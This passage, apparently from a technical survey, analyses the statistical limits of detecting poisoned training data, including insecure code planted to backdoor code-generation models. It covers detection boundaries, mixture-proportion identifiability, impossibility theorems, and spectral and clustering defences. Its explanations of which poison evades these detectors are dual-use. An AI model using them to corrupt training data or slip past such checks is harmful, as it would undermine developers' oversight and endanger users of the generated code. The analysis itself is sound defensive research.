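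The condition for locating shifted samples follows from Bayes' rule. A sample with value x has a density ratio of exp(μx − μ²/2). A typical shifted sample has a value near μ, so its ratio is about exp(μ²/2), which equals n^s. The prior odds that a sample is shifted are about n^(−β), and multiplying them by this ratio gives posterior odds of about n^(s−β). As n grows, the posterior odds increase without bound if s is greater than β and fall towards zero if s is smaller.

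Detection can succeed with much weaker shifts because the defender combines evidence from many samples. The defender counts how many values exceed some threshold and compares that with the count expected from clean data. For weak shifts the best threshold is 2μ, twice the typical value of a shifted sample. Few shifted samples exceed 2μ, but raising the threshold to that level removes an even larger share of the clean ones. At this threshold the expected excess, in standard deviations, grows roughly as n^(s−(β−1/2)), so detection requires s > β − 1/2.

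*Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) brings together the different boundaries. The last column below applies them to a million samples with β = 0.6, or about 250 shifted samples.

| Aim | Strength s must exceed | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that some samples are shifted | β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4 | 1.7 |
| Locate most of the shifted samples | β | 4.1 |
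| Locate all of them without a false alarm | (1 + √(1−β))² | 8.6 |

When β is above 3/4, the detection boundary becomes (1 − √(1−β))². Between the detection boundary and β, a defender can learn that shifted samples exist but can't find most of them. With a shift of 1.7, a defender who sees the value of a typical shifted sample would assign about a 0.1% probability that it is shifted. With a shift of 4.1, that probability is about 50%.

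These boundaries hold as n grows without limit, and a million samples is not always enough for them to be accurate. At a shift of 1.7, the count above even the best threshold would exceed the count expected with no shifted samples by only about 0.6 standard deviations. The excess reaches three standard deviations only at a shift of about 2.5, and even then, judging by its value alone, a typical shifted sample would have less than a 1% chance of being shifted.

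Donoho and Jin warn that the sample sizes required near the boundary "can become enormous". In one of their cases, with β = 1/2 and s = 0.05, detection succeeds in theory once the sample is large enough. But with ten billion samples the expected excess is 2.3 standard deviations, below the 2.5 that they use as a benchmark for clean data.

The best detection test uses ε and μ, but a defender can do almost as well without knowing them. Donoho and Jin's "higher criticism" method counts the values above each of many thresholds and takes the largest standardised excess over the count expected from clean data. They proved that, away from the detection boundary, it succeeds wherever the best test does. The defender still needs the clean distribution to calculate the expected counts.

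### Where code differs from the Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, the density ratio has no upper limit, so a detector may find a few shifted samples among the most extreme values even when it can't locate most of them. With a million samples, 250 of them shifted by 2.5, about 9 clean and 9 shifted samples have values above 4.3. Flagging those 18 gives a precision of about 50% but misses 96% of the shifted samples. Flagging only samples above a higher threshold gives higher precision.

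Poison that copies a natural pattern has no such extremes, because its density ratio never exceeds 1/p. If 250 of a million code samples are poisoned, the excess count reaches three standard deviations when p is below about 0.7%, but a sample with the pattern is more likely poisoned than clean only when p is below about 0.025%. Between these two rates, the defender can detect the attack, but no method of selecting samples by content will produce a list that is mostly poison.

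Research on watermarked text has found a similar gap. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a language model leaves in its output, and editing may erase it from some words but not others. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scheme that gives each token a score between 0 and 1. All scores are equally likely where the watermark is gone, but high scores are more likely where it survives.

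They consider rules that judge each token by its own score. If the model's effective vocabulary stays the same size as the text grows, no such rule can reliably locate even one surviving token while keeping the share of false alarms near zero. This is because the density ratio in this scheme can't exceed the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so a fixed vocabulary limits how strong the evidence from any one token can be. A test of the whole text can still detect the watermark in some of these cases.

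Blanchet and colleagues prove that, even as the vocabulary grows, these rules can't find almost all of the surviving tokens without raising many false alarms. They contrast this with Gaussian data, where a large enough shift separates almost all the shifted samples from the rest. Code can resemble either case. If the poison exactly copies a common pattern, the limit on detection is low. If it uses a form that never occurs in clean data, the density ratio is infinite, and a single example would both reveal the attack and identify a poisoned sample.

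The detection boundary also depends on the shape of the distributions. Donoho and Jin studied a family that includes the double exponential distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. For the double exponential, the required strength on their scale is 2(β − 1/2) instead of β − 1/2, and the best threshold is near μ instead of 2μ. Cai and Wu gave a formula for much more general mixtures, in which detectability depends on how the density ratio behaves in the tails of the clean distribution. This dependence on the density ratio carries over to code, unlike the assumption of normality.

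A defender who tracks many patterns will find some too rare for a normal approximation. Arias-Castro and Wang (2015) studied random counts of this kind in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*. If the expected counts are much larger than the logarithm of the number of counts, the results match those for normal data. If they are much smaller, testing each count separately is enough, with a correction for the number of tests. For 10,000 patterns the logarithm is about 9, so a pattern expected only once or twice in clean data belongs to the second case, and a handful of extra copies would stand out.

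That advantage depends on knowing the expected counts. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, studied the case where a second sample replaces them. For common patterns, higher criticism then needs twice the strength s, or about 1.4 times the shift. The loss is more serious for rare patterns, where the method detects differences of any strength on the scale they use if the expected counts are known, but fails below a certain strength if it has to use a second sample.

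## What can be identified when the clean distribution is unknown

A real defender knows neither D nor W and sees only a dataset drawn from the mixture F. A larger dataset lets the defender estimate F more precisely, but different clean distributions can produce the same F. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, so ε is not identifiable if two values of it fit F equally well.

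Suppose that 20% of the files that fetch web pages in some dataset skip the certificate check, and that planted files look just like accidentally insecure ones. The observed share, q, combines the two:

q = ε + (1−ε)p

Here ε and p are local rates, measured among files for this one task. Many pairs of values give a q of 20%.

| Natural rate p | Contamination rate ε | Chance that an insecure file is planted |
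|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 5.9% | 29% |
| 11% | 10.1% | 51% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 1% | 19.2% | 96% |

F is the same in every row, so no test that uses only the dataset can favour one row over another. Yet in the top row nobody attacked the dataset, while in the bottom row nearly every insecure file is malicious. The GitHub counts that put the natural rate near 11% would favour the middle row, but they come from outside the dataset.

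### Irreducibility

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, found a condition under which data do determine the proportions of a mixture. It rests on the maximal mixture proportion, κ(F|H), which is the largest share of a distribution H that F could contain. If H is half red balls and half blue ones, and F is 80% red and 20% blue, then H can make up at most 40% of F, because at that point it accounts for all the blue balls. In general:

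κ(F|H) = the smallest value of f(x)/h(x)

where f and h are the densities of F and H, and x ranges over the samples that H can produce.

A distribution G is irreducible with respect to H if κ(G|H) = 0, which means that G contains no share of H. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) uses this term, while the 2010 paper called such a G a "proper novelty distribution". If F mixes H with an irreducible G, then κ(F|H) equals the true share of H. Otherwise, κ(F|H) is too high because it also counts the part of H in G.

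In the Gaussian model of rare and weak shifts, D and W are irreducible with respect to each other because the ratio of their densities falls to zero in one direction and grows without limit in the other. When the poison copies a natural pattern, W is still irreducible with respect to D, because D produces secure files and W never does. D is no longer irreducible with respect to W, because D contains W with a share of p. Knowing D is therefore more useful to the defender than knowing W.

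### If the defender knows the clean distribution

With D known and W irreducible, the contamination rate is:

ε = 1 − κ(F|D)

Planted samples reduce the share of every kind of clean sample that the attacker did not copy. In the middle row of the table, secure files fall from 89% under D to 80% under F. The ratio, 0.899, equals 1 − ε, so ε is 10.1%. The defender does not need to know the planted pattern in advance, and the attacker's style does not matter as long as some kind of clean sample never appears in the poison.

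If half of the planted files were random public code, the estimate would be half of ε. This error is fairly harmless, because the files it misses come from the same distribution as clean ones. The error is worse if the attacker replaces code instead of adding it, because the formula then gives the fraction of the task's secure code that the attacker replaced, however rare the task is.

Knowing D also helps to find individual samples. Blanchard and colleagues use the fact that

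f(x)/d(x) = (1−ε) + ε × w(x)/d(x)

where d and w are the densities of D and W. Ranking samples by how much more common they are in the dataset than under D gives the same order as ranking them by the density ratio. A defender can therefore approximate the best possible detector by training a classifier to tell trusted clean samples from the suspect dataset, without a single example of poison. The limits on precision from the overlap of D and W still apply.

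Outlier detection instead flags samples that are rare under D. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this rule is optimal if the poison is spread evenly over everything D can produce, but can do arbitrarily badly otherwise. Suppose that a harmless but unusual way of fetching web pages appears in 0.1% of clean files, while a missing certificate check appears in 11% of them. An outlier detector would flag the unusual method long before the missing check. Comparing F with D would rank the missing check as more suspicious, because it is 1.8 times as common in F as in D, while the unusual method is slightly rarer in F.

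A defender has at best a sample from D, not D itself. Blanchard and colleagues construct an estimate of ε that converges to the true value as both this sample and the training set grow, and a lower confidence bound that holds for any pair of distributions. They also prove that when there are infinitely many possible samples, the only such upper bound is the useless one of 100%, because W can be almost identical to D. If an attacker republished random public code but left out one function that occurs once in ten billion samples, W would still be irreducible, and ε could be 50% without being detectable in any realistic dataset.

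Although that particular poison would do no harm, the result means that a general test can give a defender confidence that a dataset contains poison, but never that it contains none. But if the defender tests for a specific pattern that every planted sample has, and knows p, an ordinary confidence interval for q gives both an upper and a lower bound on ε.

### If the defender knows only the poison

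A catalogue of insecure patterns gives a defender some knowledge of W but none of D. Even if the defender knew W exactly, the largest share of it that F could contain would be:

κ(F|W) = ε + (1−ε)p

The largest ε consistent with the data equals q, the observed share of insecure code. This is a case of an identity in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023). The defender learns how much insecure code the dataset contains but not how much of it is malicious. That is enough for a developer who wants to remove insecure code of any origin, but if q is 20%, someone investigating an attack knows only that ε is between 0% and 20%.

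Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem in gamma spectroscopy. A detector picks up gamma rays from a source such as caesium-137 together with background radiation, which covers all the same energies. Physicists can measure the source alone in a laboratory, but the background varies from place to place, so the recordings don't determine the source's share. In code-generation training data, accidentally insecure code corresponds to the background.

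Standard estimators return the largest possible share, so they overestimate the true one by (1−ε)p, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*. In the middle row of the table the error is 9.9 percentage points, so an estimator would report 20% instead of 10.1%. Yao and colleagues also note that one can't check irreducibility without samples from the hidden distribution, and they propose an estimator meant to reduce the error when irreducibility fails. But no estimator can reliably recover the true share when copying is exact, because it would receive the same data in every row of the table and give the same answer, which could be right in at most one of them.

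Outside information can narrow the range. If the defender is sure that p is at most 15%, ε must be at least 5.9%. An upper limit on the chance that an insecure file is planted also puts an upper limit on ε, as Zhu and colleagues prove in a more general form. If investigators trace a random sample of the insecure files and conclude that at least 40% of all insecure files are innocent, then at most 60% are malicious, so ε is at most 12%.

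Sanderson and Scott (2013) prove in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* that a defender with samples from both D and W can estimate ε even when irreducibility fails, as long as D and W differ. Some recent defences assume this kind of information. *SAGE* (2026), for example, starts from a small set of training examples verified as clean or poisoned.

### If the defender knows neither

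A defender who knows neither D nor W doesn't know which pattern to count. F could be the clean distribution, with ε equal to zero, so any dataset, however heavily poisoned, could be a faithful sample of the code that some group of programmers writes.

A procedure that finds poison from F alone must therefore rule out some clean distributions in advance. For instance, it might assume that clean samples form a single cluster in a model's internal representations. Its results may well be correct, but only if the assumption holds, and the dataset alone can't confirm that it does.

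### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. Guarantees in robust statistics depend on strong assumptions about D, such as that it is roughly Gaussian, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images. The researchers argue that without one, a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data, and detecting backdoors is an ill-defined task.

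They give two main examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is a rare but plausible photograph, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it. The other example involves no poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet wrongly predict "tennis ball", which would count as a backdoor under most definitions.

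The tennis ball example is stronger than the hat example because its dataset is the same whether or not anyone means to exploit it, so nothing in the data could reveal an intention. The edited hat pictures were only somewhat realistic, and a person who knew how often cats wear hats in ordinary photographs could notice the excess. But that person would be using knowledge of D, which Khaddaj and colleagues say a defender needs.

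They sort existing defences into four families by what they assume.

| Assumption | How a defence uses it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in a model's internal representations | It looks for outliers there | The attacker anticipates the defence and avoids the separation |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | It searches for triggers of that form | The trigger has another form, such as a hat |
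| Poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | It looks for samples that don't help | The poisoned samples have correct labels and do help |
| Common features are enough for good predictions | It trains models that a few samples can't sway | Accuracy depends on features found in only a few samples |

Triggerless poison fits these assumptions poorly. It has no trigger to search for, and because the planted code is functional, training on it may improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks.

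### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of training examples. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a red square. Its strength is how much one more training example with the feature improves the model's average performance on inputs that have it. This is g(k+1) − g(k), where g(k) is that average performance when the training set contains k such examples.

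The argument for it is that a successful attack must take the model from rarely giving the attacker's answer on inputs with the trigger to giving it reliably. The attack's success rate must therefore rise steeply at some point as the number of poisoned examples grows. If some natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, and a detector would have no basis for singling out the attacker's.

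To test this, the researchers trained 100,000 classifiers for each of eight attack settings, using a random subset of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, for each classifier. They used the results to estimate how much each training example influences predictions on every other, then searched for a group whose members strongly support one another. In seven settings, the estimated strength of this support separated poisoned from clean examples with a score of at least 97 out of 100, where 50 is chance.

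In the remaining setting the score was only 61. Training on half of the data already included so many poisoned examples that adding more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the score to 99. Finding the best group exactly would have taken several days per problem, so in practice the method uses a faster approximate search without the same guarantee.

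The assumption is hard to apply to triggerless poison because Khaddaj and colleagues define features on inputs alone, and a code generator's input is the description, which this attack doesn't change. The closest available feature is the task, such as fetching a web page, but every secure sample for that task has it too. If features were defined on pairs of description and code instead, the planted pattern would be a feature, but every sample that contains the pattern by accident would also have it. Flagging all samples with that feature would give a precision of 51% in the middle row of the table.

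The argument from a successful attack is also weaker. With a natural rate of 11%, a model already writes the insecure version in about one answer in nine before any poisoning, which leaves less room for poisoning to raise that rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 samples for a task skip the certificate check. For a model that matches the frequencies in its data, one more such sample raises the share of insecure answers from 20% to about 20.1%. Adding one sample of an equally common harmless habit, such as using a preferred library, raises that habit's share by the same amount, so there is no reason to expect the planted pattern to be the strongest.

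Someone planting insecure code wants the model to produce that particular code. A popular way of naming variables would not serve that purpose, however quickly a model learns it, so the fact that a stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor does not help identify the poisoned data either.

The assumption is most plausible where almost nobody writes the insecure version, as in the wholly secure training data that Cotroneo and colleagues started from. Even there, a model might learn a harmless new coding pattern just as fast from the same number of examples.

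Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, they argue that any effective trigger attack on labelled data leaves a trace that a statistical test can find in reasonable computing time with better-than-chance accuracy. Their test finds the samples that would fit each of two datasets at a chosen confidence level, and reports an attack if the two sets of samples overlap too little. It needs a reference dataset from when the source was still clean, so the result does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues. The proof covers only classification with a finite set of labels, and only attacks that apply a trigger to existing samples, so it does not apply to triggerless poisoning of code.

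### The impossibility of universal detection

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies how often a detector must be wrong. In its setup, a fair coin determines whether a training set of N samples comes from D or from the mixture F, and the detector must identify which. The detector's risk is its probability of error, so guessing has a risk of 50%. The paper is about backdoors, but its mathematics requires only that W differs from D, so it also covers triggerless poison.

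They compare four types of detector, each with at least as much useful information as the one before.

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some extra clean samples |
| 1 | The training set and some extra clean samples |
| 2 | The training set and the clean distribution D |
| 3 | The training set, D and the poison distribution W |

A scanner that examines finished models is close to Type 0, and a defender with a trusted sample is Type 1. For Type 3, they prove a limit in terms of total variation distance (TV):

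risk ≥ 1/2 − (εN/2) × TV(D, W)

Here εN is the average number of planted samples in a poisoned dataset. If εN is 0.2, the risk is at least 40%, because most "poisoned" datasets would contain no poison. Once εN reaches a few samples and the distributions are far apart, the formula gives a negative lower bound on the risk, which is uninformative. Datasets with hundreds of planted samples can still be hard to judge, but for other reasons.

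Their main theorem concerns Type 2. Suppose there are infinitely many possible samples, and D and W can be any two distributions, overlapping or not, that are at least a certain distance apart. Then for every detector that knows D but not W, some choice of D and W makes its risk 50% or arbitrarily close to it. The detector has less information in Types 0 and 1, so the result applies there too. Pichler and colleagues derive a similar limit for deciding whether a single sample is poisoned.

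In the proof, D is uniform over a quadrillion (10¹⁵) possible samples. The attacker secretly picks a trillion of them at random and plants only those, so the total variation distance between D and W is 0.999. But a detector without the attacker's list has nothing to distinguish the planted samples from fresh draws from D unless a sample repeats, and in a dataset of 10,000 samples the chance of any repeat is at most about 1 in 20,000. This detector does little better than guessing even if the attacker planted the entire dataset. A Type 3 detector, which has the list, would need only one sample from that dataset to bring its risk down to 0.05%.

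If the number of possible samples, K, is finite, the theorem gives a minimum dataset size that grows roughly as the square root of K. To keep the risk at 10% when D and W are at least 0.999 apart, a universal detector would need at least 10¹¹⁶ samples for black-and-white images of handwritten digits. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is in the tens. For code, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁵ strings of 50 tokens, which is roughly the average length of the insecure samples in Improta's dataset. The same formula then gives a minimum of about 10¹¹¹ samples.

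This is consistent with the finding that a defender who knows D can estimate ε, because the two results fix the distributions and the dataset size in a different order. Blanchard and colleagues fix D and W and let the dataset grow, and their estimate converges to the correct value. Pichler and colleagues fix the size of the dataset and then choose the worst D and W for it. Blanchard and colleagues also prove a closely related limit. For any sample size and any estimator of ε, there is a pair of distributions for which the estimator's average error is above a fixed minimum.

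We can infer little about any particular distribution from a worst case over all distributions. Real programmers do not choose evenly among all strings of 50 tokens, most of which are gibberish, and an attacker who wants a model to write insecure code cannot plant arbitrary strings. Pichler and colleagues agree that their theorem does not rule out detection in specific settings, and they cite successful detectors as evidence. They conclude that a detector must rely on assumptions about the data or the attack.

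They also prove that such assumptions are strong enough if they narrow down the possible pairs of D and W until a general method can learn to distinguish D from W using only clean samples. A Type 1 detector with enough clean samples then does almost as well as a Type 3 detector, so the defender doesn't need to know the exact poison distribution.

In the extreme case, the defender records only whether each sample skips the certificate check, which reduces the number of possible values from 10²²⁵ to two. With a natural rate of 5%, a contamination rate of 1% and 100,000 samples, another theorem in the paper guarantees a detector with a risk below 5%, and the true risk is far lower. But the defender has to know the natural rate and which flaw to check for. If the attacker plants a different flaw in code for another task, the defender cannot detect it from these records.

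## What robust estimation and spectral detection guarantee

Any detector must assume something about the clean distribution D. A simple assumption from robust statistics is that clean data have limited spread in every direction. Outliers that pull an average far from its true value then also increase the spread, which a program can measure. Several detectors for poisoned training data apply this idea to a neural network's activations.

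### Estimating a mean despite outliers

Diakonikolas and Kane illustrate the idea by estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian when an attacker controls a share ε of the samples. Suppose clean samples have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Small deviations add up over many dimensions, so a typical clean sample lies about √d from the mean, or 50 when d is 2,500. If the attacker puts outliers at that distance but all in one direction, none of them is further out than a typical clean sample. At 1% of the data, they still move the average by 0.5.

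Outliers scattered in random directions largely cancel out. In a dataset of 100,000 samples, 1,000 of them at a distance of 50 would move the average by only about 0.016, a tenth of the ordinary sampling error. They may be impossible to tell from clean samples, but anyone who only wants the mean can leave them in. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an algorithm has to detect only the "consequential outliers", which together shift the estimate.

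Outliers that substantially shift the mean also increase the variance. If a fraction ε of the samples shifts the mean by δ in some direction, those samples must lie, on average, about δ/ε from the true mean in that direction. Their squared distances then add at least ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. In the example, ε is 1% and δ is 0.5, so the outliers add 25 to a variance that would otherwise be 1. The defender doesn't need to know the direction in advance, because a standard calculation finds the direction in which the data vary most.

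The argument fails if the clean samples themselves have erratic averages or variances. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore require a property called stability. A set of clean samples is (ε, δ)-stable if two conditions hold in every direction, even after someone deletes any share of the samples up to ε:

- The average stays within δ of the true mean.
- The variance around the true mean stays within δ²/ε of 1.

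The conditions must hold even after the worst deletion, such as removing all the samples at one extreme. A large enough set of Gaussian samples is stable with δ of order ε√log(1/ε), which is about 0.02 at ε = 1%, ignoring constant factors. If the defender can assume only that the variance is bounded, δ is of order √ε, or about 0.1. When stability holds and the corrupted data have a variance of at most 1 + λ in every direction, their plain average lies within order δ + √(ελ) of the true mean, however many outliers remain.

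The filter is an algorithm that removes samples until the variance is low enough:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is close to what clean data would have, stop and report the average of the remaining samples.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each sample lies from the average along that direction.
4. Find a distance beyond which there are many more samples than the clean distribution would produce, remove those samples, and return to step 1.

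Step 4 also removes clean samples, because the extremes of the clean distribution overlap with the outliers. Suppose 1% of the samples are outliers centred 3 standard deviations from the mean, with the same spread as the clean ones. Discarding everything more than 3 standard deviations from the mean removes half of the outliers and only 0.27% of the clean samples. But clean samples are 99 times as numerous, so they make up about a third of what the filter removes. Removing only outliers does not always give a better result. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an older method for a related problem that did this, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

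For Gaussian data, the filter can ensure that at least two thirds of the samples it removes in each round are outliers. If only the variance is bounded, a randomised version removes samples with a probability that depends on their squared distance. With probability at least two thirds, at least a 1 − 6ε fraction of the clean samples remains. At ε = 1%, this guarantee allows the filter to remove up to 6% of the clean samples, about six times the number of outliers.

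Even unlimited data can't bring the error below order ε. For example, if two Gaussian distributions have means 0.025 standard deviations apart, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can make the two mixtures identical by adding to each distribution whatever the other has in excess. An analyst then can't tell which distribution was the clean one, so any estimate of the mean is off by at least about 0.013 standard deviations in one of the two cases.

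These guarantees concern outliers that shift an average, which may not be the samples that affect the code a model writes. Planted code could change a model's answers for one task while barely moving the average of whatever the defender measures.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the variance argument to image classifiers. In the attacks they studied, someone adds a small mark to pictures from one class, such as planes, and labels them as another, such as birds. The classifier then sees a bird in any plane that carries the mark. The method did not work on the pixels themselves, so the researchers used representations, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from each picture at one of its later layers. The algorithm is as follows:

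1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each class, collect the representations of all pictures with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v in which they vary most.
4. Score each picture by its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned pictures the defender expects.
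6. Train a new network on the rest.

Unlike the filter, this procedure makes a single pass and removes a fixed quota whether or not the data is poisoned. Even a perfect ranking therefore gives a precision of at most two thirds in the poisoned class. If an attacker plants 250 pictures in one of ten classes, the algorithm removes 375 from every class, or 3,750 in total, so the overall precision can't exceed 7%. The classifier loses little from these removals, so the method suits a defender who wants a clean model.

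Tran and colleagues define when the ranking works. Two distributions D and W are ε-spectrally separable if some distance t satisfies both of these conditions:

Pr_D(distance along v > t) < ε
Pr_W(distance along v < t) < ε

Here v is the direction of greatest variance in the mixture F, and distances are measured from the mean of F. A cut-off at t then flags more than a fraction 1 − ε of the poisoned samples and less than a fraction ε of the clean ones. Because clean samples far outnumber poisoned ones, this guarantees a precision of only about one half.

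Their main lemma gives a sufficient condition. If neither distribution has a variance above σ² in any direction, and μ_D and μ_W are their means, D and W are ε-spectrally separable whenever

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The proof has two steps. First, the gap between the means adds ε(1−ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² to the variance along the line joining them. Under the condition, this is almost 6σ², much more than the variance within either distribution, so v must point roughly along that line. Second, Chebyshev's inequality limits how many samples can lie far from their own group's mean, so the two groups hardly overlap along v.

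The required gap is large, about 11 standard deviations at ε = 5% and 24 at ε = 1%, because Chebyshev's inequality covers every distribution with a finite variance. If both distributions were Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, a gap of about 5 standard deviations would be enough at ε = 1%. For a finite dataset, Tran and colleagues prove a version with the constant 10 in place of 6, which also requires the number of samples to be roughly proportional to d/ε.

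The algorithm was tested on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. With 250 planted images, the classifier usually assigned about 90% or more of marked test images to the attacker's class and kept its normal accuracy on other images. Across 18 such runs, one round of removal left no planted images in nine runs and 57 in the worst. Even in that run, the retrained classifier assigned only 2.0% of marked images to the attacker's class, compared with 1.2% for a classifier trained without poisoned data. Earlier robust methods, designed to protect a model's overall accuracy, did not reliably detect the planted images.

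The lemma can't fully explain this success, because spectral signatures can work well even where its guarantee doesn't apply. For two attacks, on the bird and cat classes, the paper reports how much the planted images shifted the average representation and how widely the clean representations varied. If 500 images were planted among 5,000 clean ones, these figures imply gaps of about 68 and 81 between the means, with clean standard deviations of about 17 and 14 in the widest direction. The lemma would require gaps of about 137 and 117, and its condition also fails if the attacker planted only 250 images. With 500 planted images, the detector still missed no more than seven in any reported run on these classes.

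### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

Activation clustering uses a similar intuition but has no supporting theorem. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network gives planted and genuine samples the same label for different reasons. It labels a genuine speed-limit sign by that sign's features, but gives a planted stop sign the same label because it detects stop-sign features together with the attacker's mark. The method takes the activations of the last hidden layer, separates them by label and reduces them to about ten dimensions. It then splits each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.

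K-means splits any data into two clusters, so the defender must still decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests for this.

| Test | Sign of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train again without the cluster, then classify it | The new model assigns the samples to another class | Correct in every case tested |
| Compare cluster sizes | One cluster is much smaller | Ambiguous: a poisoned class split 29 to 71, and a clean one 30 to 70 |
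| Measure how well two clusters fit | The fit is good | Scores for clean and poisoned classes overlapped slightly |

The F1-score was almost 100% on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. It was 100% on film reviews with a made-up signature as the trigger, and on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits gave an F1-score of only 16%.

The retraining test depends on planted samples having come from another class. A rough equivalent for code would be to train a generator without the suspect cluster and check whether it still produces that kind of code. But removing the examples of any uncommon coding pattern, harmless or not, would make the generator less likely to reproduce it, so for triggerless poison the test would need some other way to tell harmful clusters from harmless ones.

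*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness of spectral signatures, that the direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose clean data have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the samples are poison that lies 11 units away in the narrow direction. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 7, still far below 100, so spectral signatures would rank the samples along the wrong direction. If the defender first rescales the data so that the clean part has a variance of 1 in every direction, the poison's direction has the greatest variance.

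This rescaling, called whitening, requires the covariance of the clean data, which describes their spread in every direction. SPECTRE estimates it in four steps that end with a list of suspects:

1. Reduce the representations to a smaller number of dimensions.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust method that limits the influence of outliers.
3. Whiten all the data with these estimates.
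4. Score each sample by a compromise between its overall distance from the centre and its distance along the direction of greatest variance, then remove the highest scores.

Hayase and colleagues compared the three detectors on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often an attack triggered by a single coloured pixel still worked after removal and retraining.

| Planted images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
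|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 planted images, both older detectors raised the share of poison because they removed mostly clean data. Activation clustering failed even though the researchers specified which cluster it should remove images from. The results with 250 images differ sharply from those of Tran and colleagues, who removed most of the poison in every run on the same dataset. How well spectral signatures work seems to depend heavily on details such as the trigger and the layer.

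The researchers also split the planted images into two or three groups with different pixels, which spreads the poison over several directions. Spectral signatures brought the success rate below 1% in only one of the nine pixel attacks, while SPECTRE did so in all nine. Improta expects poison in code to also affect several directions at once, because code is much more varied than images.

The guarantee behind SPECTRE is weaker than these results suggest. Its robust covariance estimate is accurate if the clean data are Gaussian and the number of samples is of order d²/ε². With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 5%, that is almost seven billion samples before any constant factors, whereas each class had 5,000. Reducing the data to 20 dimensions would still require about 160,000. SPECTRE also missed all the poison in at least one experiment when the number of dimensions was fixed at 20, so Hayase and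 colleagues choose the number separately for each dataset. Their rule for choosing it removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case, but there is no proof that it will work on other datasets.

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which also appeared as *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, gives a proof for a simplified setting and shows why the whitening must be robust. Ordinary whitening uses the covariance of the whole dataset, including the poison, so the mixture ends up with the same variance in every direction and the algorithm's choice of direction is effectively random. The paper also constructs a case without whitening in which the poison lies close to the centre along the chosen direction. Removing extreme samples then removes only clean ones, which raises the share of poison.

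### How common the planted pattern may be

Tran and colleagues' condition limits how common an insecure pattern can be in clean code. None of the papers cited here derives this limit, but it follows from a short calculation.

Let r be the density ratio, and let g be any number that a program computes from a sample. The average of r under D is 1. The gap between the averages of g under W and under D therefore equals the average, under D, of (r − 1) times the deviation of g from its own clean average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

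(gap between the averages of g)² ≤ χ² × (variance of g under D)

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence of W from D, is the average of (r − 1)² under D. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) gives the sharper statement that χ² is the largest value, over all g, of the squared gap divided by the variance.

To apply this to a representation, let g be a sample's position along the line through the two means. The variance of g under D is at most σ², so ‖μ_D − μ_W‖² is at most σ²χ².

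For poison that copies a natural pattern with rate p, the density ratio is 1/p in a fraction p of the clean samples and 0 in the rest. The average of r² is then p × (1/p)² = 1/p, and subtracting 1 gives χ² = 1/p − 1. The lemma needs a squared gap of at least 6σ²/ε, so it can apply only if

6/ε ≤ 1/p − 1, or equivalently p ≤ ε/(6 + ε)

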